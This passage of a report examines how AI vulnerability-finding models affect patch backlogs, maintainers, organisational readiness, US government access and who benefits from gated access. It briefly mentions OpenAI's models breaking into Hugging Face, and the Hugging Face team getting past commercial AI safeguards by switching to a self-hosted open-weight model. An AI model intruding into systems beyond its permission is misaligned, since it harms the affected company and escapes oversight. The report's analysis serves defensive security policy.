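| Maintainers get enough help to fix twice as many | 100 | 60 | 400 |
| Better triage removes 30 duplicates and harmless bugs a week | 70 | 30 | 400 |
| Better triage and twice the fixes | 70 | 60 | 100 |

In this example, removing 30 unnecessary reports a week slows the backlog's growth as much as fixing 30 more flaws, and is probably cheaper. But the backlog still grows in every row because arrivals exceed fixes.

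Fixing the most serious flaws first doesn't shrink the backlog, but it can greatly reduce the risk. If 20 of the 100 flaws found each week are serious, the maintainers can fix all 20 and ten others. After ten weeks they still have a backlog of 700, but none of it is serious. This only works if the severity ratings are right, and in Anthropic's May sample, over a third of the findings the model rated high or critical turned out to be less serious or not real.

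Slowing down the reports mostly moves the backlog from the maintainers to the finder. If the finder passes on only 30 flaws a week, the maintainers can keep up, but another 70 a week accumulate on the finder's list. Those flaws are still in the software, where someone else may find them. The maintainers do get the most important reports first, if the finder chooses well.

Arrivals may eventually fall, since many of these flaws are old and each needs to be found only once. Stenberg expects arrivals to slow at some point. Even if they dropped to 20 a week after the tenth week, the maintainers would reduce the backlog by only ten a week and would need another 70 weeks to clear it.

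The real figures are worse than the example. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's totals grew by about 150 reported flaws and 23 patches a week. The reports went to hundreds of projects, which had received an average of seven or eight each by November. Each project had its own queue, and some will have cleared theirs while others made no progress. Anthropic is also only one of many sources of reports.

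### Sending fixes along with the reports

Several programmes now help maintainers with the work that follows a finding. Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, partners with Anthropic to help maintainers process and triage reports. Its clearest result so far is at Apache, where it ran Mythos-based scans on two projects. Apache's security team found the results specific and well reasoned, which helped persuade the Apache Software Foundation to run its own scans, using threat models its projects helped prepare, instead of waiting for outside reports.

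OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started a programme called Patch the Planet in June. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers review findings before maintainers see them. An engineer first discusses the project with its maintainers, then spends a week on the code and submits patches as well as reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, engineers using GPT-5.5-Cyber proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37. Some of the changes were new tests or ordinary engineering help rather than fixes for flaws.

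Maintainers can fix flaws very quickly when the reports are good. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours.

The programme has since grown to 72 codebases, and a backlog has grown with it. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 issues, of which 679 have a patch. Maintainers have accepted 472 of those patches, or about 70%, but two-thirds of the issues still have no patch. This seems to conflict with Stenberg's remark that the fix is usually quick, probably because he knows curl extremely well, while an outside engineer has a week to learn somebody else's program.

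GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried sending far fewer reports. In a pilot with six open-source projects, they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. A Microsoft model did the first scan, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix. The researchers spent about two days on each project. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) that maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 by 15 November. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

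Microsoft used the same bug-finding system, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 merged fixes from 59 reports. For eight of the flaws, a demonstrated exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
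| Patch the Planet | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft's six-project pilot, to 15 November | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft's Linux kernel research, November | 59 | 38 | 64% |

The programmes that sent the fewest reports had the highest share fixed, probably due in part to careful checking and the choice of projects. The six projects in the pilot had already received help from GitHub's fund for open-source security, and companies employ many Linux kernel developers. Anthropic contacted 680 projects, some of which may have nobody available to make fixes. Its scans still led to more fixes than the other three programmes combined, despite the low percentage fixed.

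Expert time limits how many projects can be checked. At two days per project, checking the 680 projects Anthropic has contacted would take 1,360 working days, or about six years for one person. A large technology company could afford that, but it would cover only one round of checking, and projects keep changing their code.

Written threat models save some of that time. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a Python cryptography project, filtered out many false alarms before they reached a maintainer. It considers duplicate reports the easiest problem, because even simple AI tools can compare a new report with existing ones.

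### Patches written by models

If writing patches is the bottleneck, models could write them, and by June many Glasswing partners were using models to do so. Opinions differ on how good the patches are.

The least encouraging evidence comes from the password-manager company 1Password, which asked models to fix complex, newly discovered flaws and gave them a mixture of right and wrong information about those flaws. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26% of the patches removed the flaw without creating a new security problem or wrongly changing the program. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, about 37.5% of the patches that resolved the original flaw were fragile, because they added a check that blocked the known attack but left the underlying mistake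 in place.

Trail of Bits disputes the study and has responded by publishing data on human and AI patches from its own work. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that the system that graded the patches was wrong about one time in three and that the study did not measure how often human programmers succeed at the same task. Humans made mistakes on the same code. The maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which contained a bug that let a client crash the server.

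Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* found that the best coding agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of 63 flaws, and the weakest about 36. These results are much better than 1Password's 26%, probably in large part because Team Atlanta chose its flaws to cover a wide range of real projects rather than to be especially hard. Both tests predate the models on sale in December.

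Reviewing a model's patch is usually less work than writing one, but a maintainer who receives 40 patches still has to review each of them. Fragile patches are a particular worry because they pass the most obvious test, which is to rerun the original exploit, but leave the underlying mistake in place. The maintainer closes the report, and an attacker may later find another way to reach the same mistake.

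### From patch to installation

After maintainers merge a fix, users still need a release that contains it. Only 14 of the 55 fixes in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot had reached an official release by 15 November, 商傳媒 reported. Some of the rest were presumably waiting for the next scheduled version.

Sometimes a release is missing a fix. Many projects support several versions at once, and somebody has to copy each security fix from the main code into the older versions (backporting). The security researcher Roi Nisimi looked for fixes that exist in the main code but are missing from released versions. Attackers can run such searches too, and Bressers notes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), a podcast episode about the research, that the searches used to be very hard and are now very easy.

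Open-source projects usually work in public, so attackers can study a merged fix before any user can install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, so keeping the other details secret is less useful. Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster. The disclosure convention gives users 45 days, but that offers little protection if an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch.

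Installing patches is often the slowest step. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, as cited by Resilient Cyber, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. The median time to fix one was 43 days. Organisations have the strongest reason to fix these flaws, so less urgent ones probably take longer. The report came out before June, so its figures don't show how organisations have coped with the larger numbers of patches since then.

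A flaw that took two weeks to patch and another 43 days to install would stay open for about eight weeks after the maintainers heard of it, even if they released the patch as soon as it was ready. Part of the delay is justified, because a hospital or factory has to test that an update does not break its equipment, and may need to wait until it can switch the equipment off. More patches mean more tests. An organisation that installs updates once a month can take a larger batch each time, but if something breaks, it has more changes to search through for the cause.

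Anthropic advises software makers to release updates more often and make them easy to install, and the organisations that run the software to test and deploy them faster. It also recommends protections that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. Organisations can put these in place without knowing which flaws the models will find next.

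## Which organisations are ready?

There is no good count of the organisations that could use a restricted model safely and fix what it finds. Most surveys of security teams either predate Mythos Preview or ask about AI in general. These surveys and the known cases suggest that large software makers with their own security engineers are the best prepared, and that many mid-sized companies and local governments lack something important. In the US government, politics and ageing systems have been obstacles.

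### What the surveys measure

The most useful figures come from governments and professional associations. ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled professionals early in 2026, and had surveyed security staff for its *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025). In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office questioned a representative sample of businesses and charities between August and December 2025 for their official *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

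The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, by the association of state chief information officers (NASCIO) and the consultancy Deloitte, reports answers from the chief information security officers (CISOs) of all 50 US states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. The best source on federal agencies is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

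| Source | Who | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, 2025 | Over 3,800 security professionals | Is your security team understaffed? | 55% said yes |
| ISACA, 2026 | Over 3,400 professionals in security, audit and related work | How quickly could you halt an AI system after a security incident? | Within an hour: 32%. Longer: 7%. Did not know: 56% |
| ISACA, 2026 | The same people | How do humans oversee what AI does? | Approve most actions first: 36%. Did not know: 20% |
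| DSIT and the Home Office | UK businesses | Do you monitor what users do on your systems? | 30% said yes |
| DSIT and the Home Office | UK businesses | Do you have a formal plan for responding to incidents? | All: 25%. Medium-sized: 57%. Large: 76% |
| DSIT and the Home Office | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Do you have practices for managing its security risks? | 24% said yes |
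| NASCIO and Deloitte | 51 state and territory CISOs | Do your staff have the skills they need? | 22% said yes, down from 47% in 2024 |
| GAO | 23 federal agencies, August 2023 | Does the agency meet all the federal rules on keeping logs? | 3 did, and 17 were at the lowest level, "not effective" |

GAO compared agencies with a written standard. The other figures are self-reported, which makes them weak evidence. For example, in a survey of 500 CISOs by Kai, a security company, 89% called their organisations prepared for AI-driven attacks, but only 28% said "very prepared", and 60% said they took more than a week to fix a critical vulnerability, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Kai has a commercial interest in such findings, but the contrast between the answers is still a good reason to prefer questions about specific practices.

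ISACA's question about how quickly an organisation could halt an AI system closely matches one of Nik Kale's five tests for a company that wants to connect a restricted model. Of the respondents, 56% couldn't give a time. Some of them were auditors or privacy specialists who may not know what their colleagues can do, so the share of organisations without a way to halt a system is probably lower. But the 32% who said they could do it within an hour may never have tried.

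Inventories are harder to assess. The closest official evidence is a later GAO report on a US programme that gives federal agencies tools for monitoring their networks. GAO found problems with the quality of the programme's data and recommended new guidance on keeping track of cloud systems. The logging figures are more than three years old, and agencies may have improved since. There is no good figure for how many organisations have an isolated test environment.

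Estimates of AI use in security teams vary widely. Tarre (2026), in *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed*, reports that 83% of organisations in a survey by the professional association ISSA and the research firm Omdia were using AI for security or planning to. KPMG found that 24% had fully integrated AI into their security programmes and 53% had partly done so. In ISACA's 2025 survey, the most common use was threat detection, at 32%. An organisation may count as a user because a product it already owned has gained an AI feature, as several state CISOs said had happened to them. None of these figures distinguishes that kind of use from running an agent that writes exploits.

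### Software makers, security firms and banks

The companies that have published the most about Mythos Preview, such as Mozilla and Cloudflare, had strong security teams before they got it. Anthropic also picked its early partners, so their results are a poor guide to what an average company would achieve.

Security firms have staff who can judge findings, but they often work on other people's code, which probably contributes to Trail of Bits' backlog of unpatched open-source issues. Banks own much of their code and can change it themselves. JPMorganChase joined Project Glasswing in April. But banks seem to have published far less than software makers about what they found or fixed, so any ranking of the two would be a guess.

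Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July, shows how a well-prepared company can cope without a restricted model. Its security team first tried to investigate the break-in with commercial AI services, but the services' safeguards blocked the work. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself. Ondrejka (2026) writes in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the team reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days such work usually takes.

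Using a large model for the analysis required good logs, suitable hardware and staff who could set the model up during an emergency. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, but most companies would probably have had to do the analysis by hand or wait for outside help.

### Mid-sized companies

The overall UK figures understate how ready the likely applicants are, because most British businesses are very small and many have no code of their own to scan. The figures for medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees) are more relevant. DSIT and the Home Office found that 57% of them had a formal cyber security strategy and 57% had an incident response plan. Only 30% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses. A company that doesn't know which suppliers' software it depends on will struggle to decide what to scan or whom to tell about a flaw.

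The share of small businesses that had carried out a cyber security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber attacks fell from 53% to 44%. Only 47% of all businesses required two-factor authentication, which Anthropic requires even in its lowest tier for organisations. A company can turn it on for one account in an afternoon, so this requirement alone would not exclude many. But a company that does not yet require two-factor authentication has probably not rehearsed cutting off an AI agent either.

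Many small firms already pay an external provider to handle security. Among micro businesses (fewer than ten employees), 44% had one, up from 39%. For these firms, the provider's readiness matters most.

### Hospitals, utilities and local government

In 2026, 63% of state CISOs were not very confident, or not confident at all, that local governments and public universities could protect their information, up from 35% in 2022. This is a second-hand judgement, but state security teams often work with these bodies and see some of their incidents.

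States differ widely in how much they can help local bodies. One state CISO told NASCIO and Deloitte that the state's security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks around the clock, already served cities, counties and school districts. Another said the state had no such centre and paid vendors to do the work. Six CISOs took part in regional centres that pool staff and data. A town in the first state could plausibly benefit from a restricted model that the state runs on its behalf, while a town in the second would have to find its own supplier.

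Very little is public about how hospitals, water companies and power operators have fared with restricted models. Anthropic began admitting more of them in June, but the detailed accounts still come mostly from technology companies. Hospitals and utilities typically buy much of their software, so a model might find a flaw that only the supplier can fix, in equipment that the operator can't easily switch off. There is no good measurement of how many could handle that, and figures for businesses in general are not a reliable guide.

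Open-source projects vary at least as much, so an average for the whole group would be misleading. The Apache Software Foundation has a security team and could run its own scans, while many other projects depend on a few overloaded volunteers.

### What happened inside the US government

A political dispute determined when many US federal agencies could start using Anthropic's Mythos. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. A judge blocked the designation in March, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

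The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was nevertheless using Mythos Preview by April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian agencies and services such as power and water, had no access. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, though it is unclear whether this contributed to the delay. The White House budget office was studying the model but had no plans to change its policy on agencies' access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

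By June, federal agencies' technology chiefs were frustrated, according to five anonymous sources in Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). One said many agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used Mythos, and blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office. Others mainly wanted instructions for using the model to look for flaws. Anthropic had briefed the chiefs itself in May because nobody in the government had.

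CISA reportedly got full access to Mythos Preview at about the same time, still without clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The NSA's analysts had tested Mythos in classified settings and been impressed, so a lack of skill probably wasn't what stopped them.

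CISA quickly put its access to use. By 6 July, a team that assesses security across the government was scanning agencies' code with Mythos and had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal that cited two sources. Reuters could not establish how serious the flaws were or how much code the team had covered, and didn't report whether anyone had fixed them.

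### The complaint in War on the Rocks

On 11 August, Ondrejka argued in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks that the government still had not solved the access problem. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president had promised national security staff the most capable models "without delay". But Ondrejka wrote that American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement, compliance checks and audits, while attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or whatever else works. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands, and acknowledged a commercial interest in the rules the article calls for.

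The article's main example is Hugging Face, a private company. Commercial safeguards, rather than government procurement, stopped its investigators. The technology chiefs' complaints in June are better evidence for Ondrejka's case, but they were partly out of date by August because CISA had been using Mythos Preview for two months.

Federal staff could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by then, according to Kelley (2026) in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. They had access through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise with FedRAMP authorisation, the government's security approval for cloud services. This helps with ordinary work, but it would help much less with advanced security work if the usual safeguards applied, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all such requests in OpenAI's tests.

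The White House does not seem to have answered the article directly. The closest thing to a defence came two months earlier, when one of Defense One's sources said that the cyber director's office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. The source added that access was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check the findings and decide what to do about them. Ondrejka concedes that easier access for defenders also carries a risk, because an intruder could steal a verified defender's credentials.

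In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate government and industry work on vulnerabilities. Ondrejka supports it but says it has not solved the access problem. A practitioner named Krell raised a different problem in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. Federal agencies already miss mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are known to use, and better coordination does not supply the engineers or planned downtime needed to install fixes.

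### Is the model or the organisation the limit?

Many practitioners think that old systems, poor inventories and slow approval of changes hold organisations back more than the lack of a better model. The state survey partly supports this view. 65% of CISOs listed old infrastructure among their five biggest barriers, 59% listed a lack of budget, up from 35% in 2024, and 41% listed a lack of staff. Eight states reported budget cuts.

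One CISO said the state's monitoring tools block some attacks automatically, but in many other cases analysts have to wait for permission from a local government or university before they act. A stronger model would not shorten that wait. The CISO thought the state would have to let software respond first and have people review the response afterwards.

But NASCIO and Deloitte sent out the survey in late October 2025, when no restricted cyber model existed. The CISOs could not have named lack of access to one as a barrier, so their answers can't show which problem is bigger. Equal numbers of them named old infrastructure and the growing sophistication of attacks as barriers.

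CISA is a counterexample because it found many flaws within about four weeks of getting full access, despite having lost staff. Lack of access does seem to have limited its ability to find flaws. Fixing them is a separate problem, because CISA was scanning code across the government and other agencies may have to make the repairs. Some federal technology chiefs had already reached a similar conclusion in June. While they waited for Mythos, they worked with industry to speed up patching and automate more of the repairs, which would help whether or not they got the model.

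The practitioners are probably right about the typical organisation, which has a backlog of known flaws and could find many more with a general-access model. They are less clearly right about a company like Mozilla, which had the staff and the harness and found far more flaws once it had a better model. Nobody appears to have tested this properly by giving the same model to organisations with good and bad inventories and counting the flaws each had fixed after, say, 90 days.

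### Do short-staffed teams gain the most?

If AI can do the work of missing staff, the weakest organisations should gain the most from it. Many security teams can't afford enough staff. In a survey of 16,029 security professionals by the certification association ISC2 (2025), 36% reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs. A third said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately, according to ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down*.

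Evidence from state governments offers some support for the idea. Security teams in 23 of them already use generative AI, and teams in another 21 plan to within a year. One CISO uses it to sort security alerts and summarise events, and another uses it to draft incident plans and risk assessments. A small team has to do these jobs anyway, and mistakes in a draft are fairly easy to catch.

Across the profession, though, the savings are hard to see. ISC2 (2026) asked 856 security professionals how AI had affected the time they spend on hands-on work, and 35% said less time, 32% more and 33% no change. These figures make a large, general saving unlikely, but they don't separate small teams from large ones, so they don't rule out a benefit for the smallest. In the ISSA and Omdia survey, many professionals said their jobs had become harder even as their employers spent more on AI tools.

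The type of work may explain much of the split. AI saves time when it helps with existing work, such as sorting alerts or reading logs. Searching for new vulnerabilities adds work, because somebody has to check every finding. An April briefing described by SANS urged organisations to point AI agents at their own code that same week, but also warned them to plan for burnout as disclosures increased without extra staff or tools.

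Skills matter as well as headcount. In 2025, ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of the worldwide shortage of security staff because respondents had come to consider missing skills a bigger problem than missing people, according to its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). In the 2026 survey, 62% did not think AI had reduced the need for basic security skills, and 80% called it very important to know when to overrule the AI. Two experienced engineers might therefore get a great deal from a restricted model, while two generalists would do better to start with alerts and logs and leave the search for new flaws to a partner that can also check the results.

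## Who gains from gated access, and who is left out?

The software makers that got Mythos Preview first have made the largest measured gains, and their customers benefit when they install the updates. Organisations that write much of their own code but employ few security staff have gained much less. The gap in access has narrowed since April, because Anthropic and OpenAI now take applications from small organisations, and OpenAI subsidises some of these organisations. Little is public about what these newer users have found or fixed.

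### Software makers with early access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public vulnerability records to compare 13 early members of Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. It measured how each group's disclosures changed after April and took the difference between the two changes, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out.

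From April to September, the members disclosed about 120% more flaws than if they had followed the Chinese firms' trend. The average member had been publishing 29 a month, so this amounts to about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. As a check, Mosk repeated the analysis as if access had begun a year earlier and found no effect.

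Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, work under different disclosure rules and had to rely on weaker models. Mosk also compared the members with 26 large firms outside China and found an increase of only about 40%, with a wide margin of error. That comparison stops in May, before Anthropic admitted more organisations. The gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so timing explains some of the difference between the two estimates.

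The clearest sign that access itself helped is the rise in flaws found by members' own security teams. Before getting access, the average member published about 4 such flaws a month; afterwards, it published 32. But these account for only about a third of the overall increase in published flaws. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other Glasswing members, but many were probably using general-access models, so Mythos Preview may not have caused the whole increase.

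The records also leave out some benefits. Anthropic says many partners use the model to check new code before they release it. Flaws fixed at that stage do not appear in public databases.

Members also kept up with repairs, at least for the flaws that outsiders can see. Mosk looked at reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, and could rule out a slowdown in repairs of more than about 13%. This figure would not include a backlog of flaws that members have found but not yet published.

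### Their customers

The best argument that the benefits spread is that one fix can protect a very large number of people. When Google repairs Chrome, everyone who installs the update is safer, including small companies that have never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic chose partners with this in mind. For most of those it added in June, it estimates that an attack could harm more than 100 million people. How many people are safer today depends instead on what the partners have fixed and who has installed the fixes.

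Fixes also reach users through organisations that never had the model. Linux distributions, such as Debian and Ubuntu, package open-source software into complete operating systems. Mosk found that the security teams at four distributions shipped fixes for flaws that members found a median of one day after publication, the same as before. A hospital that runs Ubuntu can therefore benefit from a scan at a company it has no dealings with.

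Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes, and the number of flaws in members' products that attackers exploited did not clearly change. So nobody can yet say how many break-ins customers have avoided.

Customers who receive updates automatically benefit with almost no effort. Mosk estimates that the 13 members together disclosed roughly 470 more flaws a month. Organisations that have to test each update before installing it spend more staff time as a result.

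### Independent researchers and open-source maintainers

Large software companies have long run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for each valid report of a flaw. After April, these researchers were competing with the companies' own teams, which had a much stronger model.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. If they moved because flaws in members' code had become harder to find, companies without access gained some of the attention that members no longer needed.

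The shift is small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had worked mainly on members' code, it comes to about one fewer flaw in that code every two years, and part of it may be the continuation of a decline that began in 2025. Mosk counted credited flaws rather than income, so the study can't show whether these researchers are worse off. Since October, they have been able to apply to use Mythos 5.2 themselves for defensive work.

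Open-source maintainers get free help from the models, but also a lot of extra work. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can pay for it, while the volunteers whose code those companies depend on must handle the vulnerability reports. The growing backlog of reported but unpatched vulnerabilities supports this.

O'Shei's point about cost is weaker, since a maintainer can now apply for the lowest tier at either company with an ordinary paid plan. Some maintainers also get skilled help through OpenAI and Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet, which more than 30 projects had agreed to join by June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. The projects named in the article are all well known, including the programming languages Go and Python. An obscure library with one maintainer probably has less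 chance of being noticed, even if thousands of programs depend on it.

### Security vendors, consultancies and banks

A security vendor with access can benefit by fixing its own products and by selling services that use the model. Akamai, which runs a large content delivery network and sells security products, hopes to do both, according to a statement on OpenAI's partner page. By September, OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, the vendors include Cisco and the sign-in company Okta, and the uses include application security and attack monitoring.

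These products can bring the models to customers who would never apply for access. They also give admitted vendors an advantage over competitors that have to work with a general-access model and its refusals. So far the public evidence is mostly launch statements from the vendors' executives. None of them shows how many flaws customers have fixed or how much business the vendors have won.

Consultancies gain in a similar way. A client that cannot triage findings itself has to pay someone who can, and the partner route limits that work to firms the model's maker has approved.

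The gains to banks are harder to assess. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, although the chair of the US Federal Reserve had warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model, as Mosk recounts. A bank rarely publishes flaws in software that only it uses, so vulnerability records contain almost no evidence of what JPMorganChase gained. If it fixed flaws in its own systems, its customers benefited without installing anything.

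At first, other financial institutions got information rather than access. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. Small banks had to wait until September for a subsidy aimed at them.

### What a partner's scan cannot reach

Suppose a manufacturer with 200 employees has no access to a restricted model. It benefits from other organisations' scans in some parts of its systems and not in others:

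| What the manufacturer uses | Does someone else's scan help? | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, Chrome and Cisco network equipment | Yes. All three makers have had access since April | Install the updates |
| An open-source library inside a product it bought | Perhaps, if someone has scanned the library and its maintainers have fixed it | Wait for the supplier to include the fix, then update |
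| Stock-control software from a small supplier | Only if the supplier scans its own code or hires someone to do so | Ask the supplier |
| An ordering website that its own staff wrote | Only for the standard components | Scan the rest of the code, or pay for a scan |
| Firewall rules, passwords and staff permissions | No | Check them itself |

An attacker needs only one way in, so fixes to the first two rows may not help much if the ordering website has an obvious flaw. When New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre got access in June, B2B News' *The gap is not theoretical anymore* pointed out that this did not help a business owner running an unpatched system.

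Many organisations lack the money or skills to deal with the items in the last three rows. The World Economic Forum's *Closing the cyber equity gap* (2026) describes schools, medical practices and civil society groups as below a "security poverty line". They are among the least able to protect themselves, and an attack can hurt them badly.

Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* gives companies outside Glasswing the usual advice to use general-access models, which already find serious bugs in most code. This is good advice for a company with programmers, but a medical practice with no technical staff could not use the results from either a general-access or a restricted model.

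### Baloo's argument about rich and poor defenders

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer at the security company Aisle, argues that restrictions make this inequality worse. Security companies have a commercial interest in easy access to strong models, so Baloo is not neutral, but that does not make the argument wrong.

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Baloo first gives the best case for restrictions. A capable model lets anyone use expertise that takes years to develop. The most advanced state hackers do not need it, but many less skilled people could attempt attacks previously beyond them. Restrictions could reduce the number of these attackers and gain time, even if they do not stop the most determined ones.

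Baloo then makes three objections. First, defenders need the same abilities as attackers, because they cannot judge how serious a flaw is without understanding how someone would exploit it. Second, security teams have to work within budgets and purchasing rules, which attackers mostly do not. Third, small companies cannot make up for a missing tool by hiring people, as large ones can. AI could supply some of the skills a small team lacks, so restricting it "can widen existing inequalities in cybersecurity outcomes".

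Baloo cites the US restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s as a precedent, and argues that they mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects its users, while an exploit-writing model can directly help an attacker.

The third objection was strongest in April, when small companies could not apply for Mythos Preview. It is weaker now that the lower tiers are open to small organisations and Mythos 5.2 costs the same as the general-access version. But the evidence required for the upper tiers still favours established security teams.

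The objection also assumes that a small team could use the model well if it had access. Because a search for new flaws creates work for people, a wealthy company could pull further ahead even if everyone had the same access. The best test would be to compare how many flaws large and small organisations fix after they gain access, but nobody appears to have published those figures.

### What credits and subsidies have delivered

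Both companies have promised large sums to widen access. Most of the money takes the form of free or cheaper use of their own models:

| Promise | What it covers | Public evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: up to $100 million in credits | Use of Mythos Preview by Glasswing members and later participants | Members found over 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. How much credit they used is not public |
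| Anthropic, April: $4 million in donations | Open-source security organisations | Alpha-Omega helps maintainers handle reports |
| OpenAI, before September: up to $1 million in credits, plus access and technical help | US states and water utilities, after attacks on water systems | OpenAI reports that teams developed patches and confirmed fixes while the systems kept running |
| OpenAI, September: $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support for essential services | A training pilot for public bodies and water systems. How much recipients have used is not public |
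| OpenAI, September: free access for Ukraine | Government teams protecting civilian infrastructure | No results yet |

If Anthropic had divided the full $100 million in credits equally among its roughly 200 Glasswing members, each would have received about $500,000. That would be a minor discount for a company the size of Microsoft, but it would matter far more to a water company. Anthropic has not said how it divided the credits. The donations, which recipients can spend on people, total $4 million.

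OpenAI aimed its programme more directly at organisations with little money. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that water and electricity companies have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) prioritises these utilities, along with state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The programme starts in the United States, and OpenAI wants recipients to use the full $1 billion within six months, or by early March 2027.

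That may be difficult, because using the credits takes staff time. In the example of a mid-sized firm's first project, staff time cost about six times as much as the model and its monitoring. At that ratio, recipients would need about $6 billion of staff time to use $1 billion of credits. If their scans used ten times as many tokens for the same staff time, they would still need about $600 million. Organisations that qualify because they are short of staff could hardly supply either amount in six months.

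Training and shared support could matter more than the credits. OpenAI's pilot works through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which already sends threat warnings to thousands of American public bodies and helps them with incidents. The pilot's first participants get guided training and help checking findings and organising repairs. If this works, the centre could offer the same support to many towns that could not run a scan alone.

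The programmes are still small compared with the need. In September OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Partner products and code scanners can reach many of those without approval, so the number of approved accounts understates how many organisations benefit.

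### Countries with few admitted organisations

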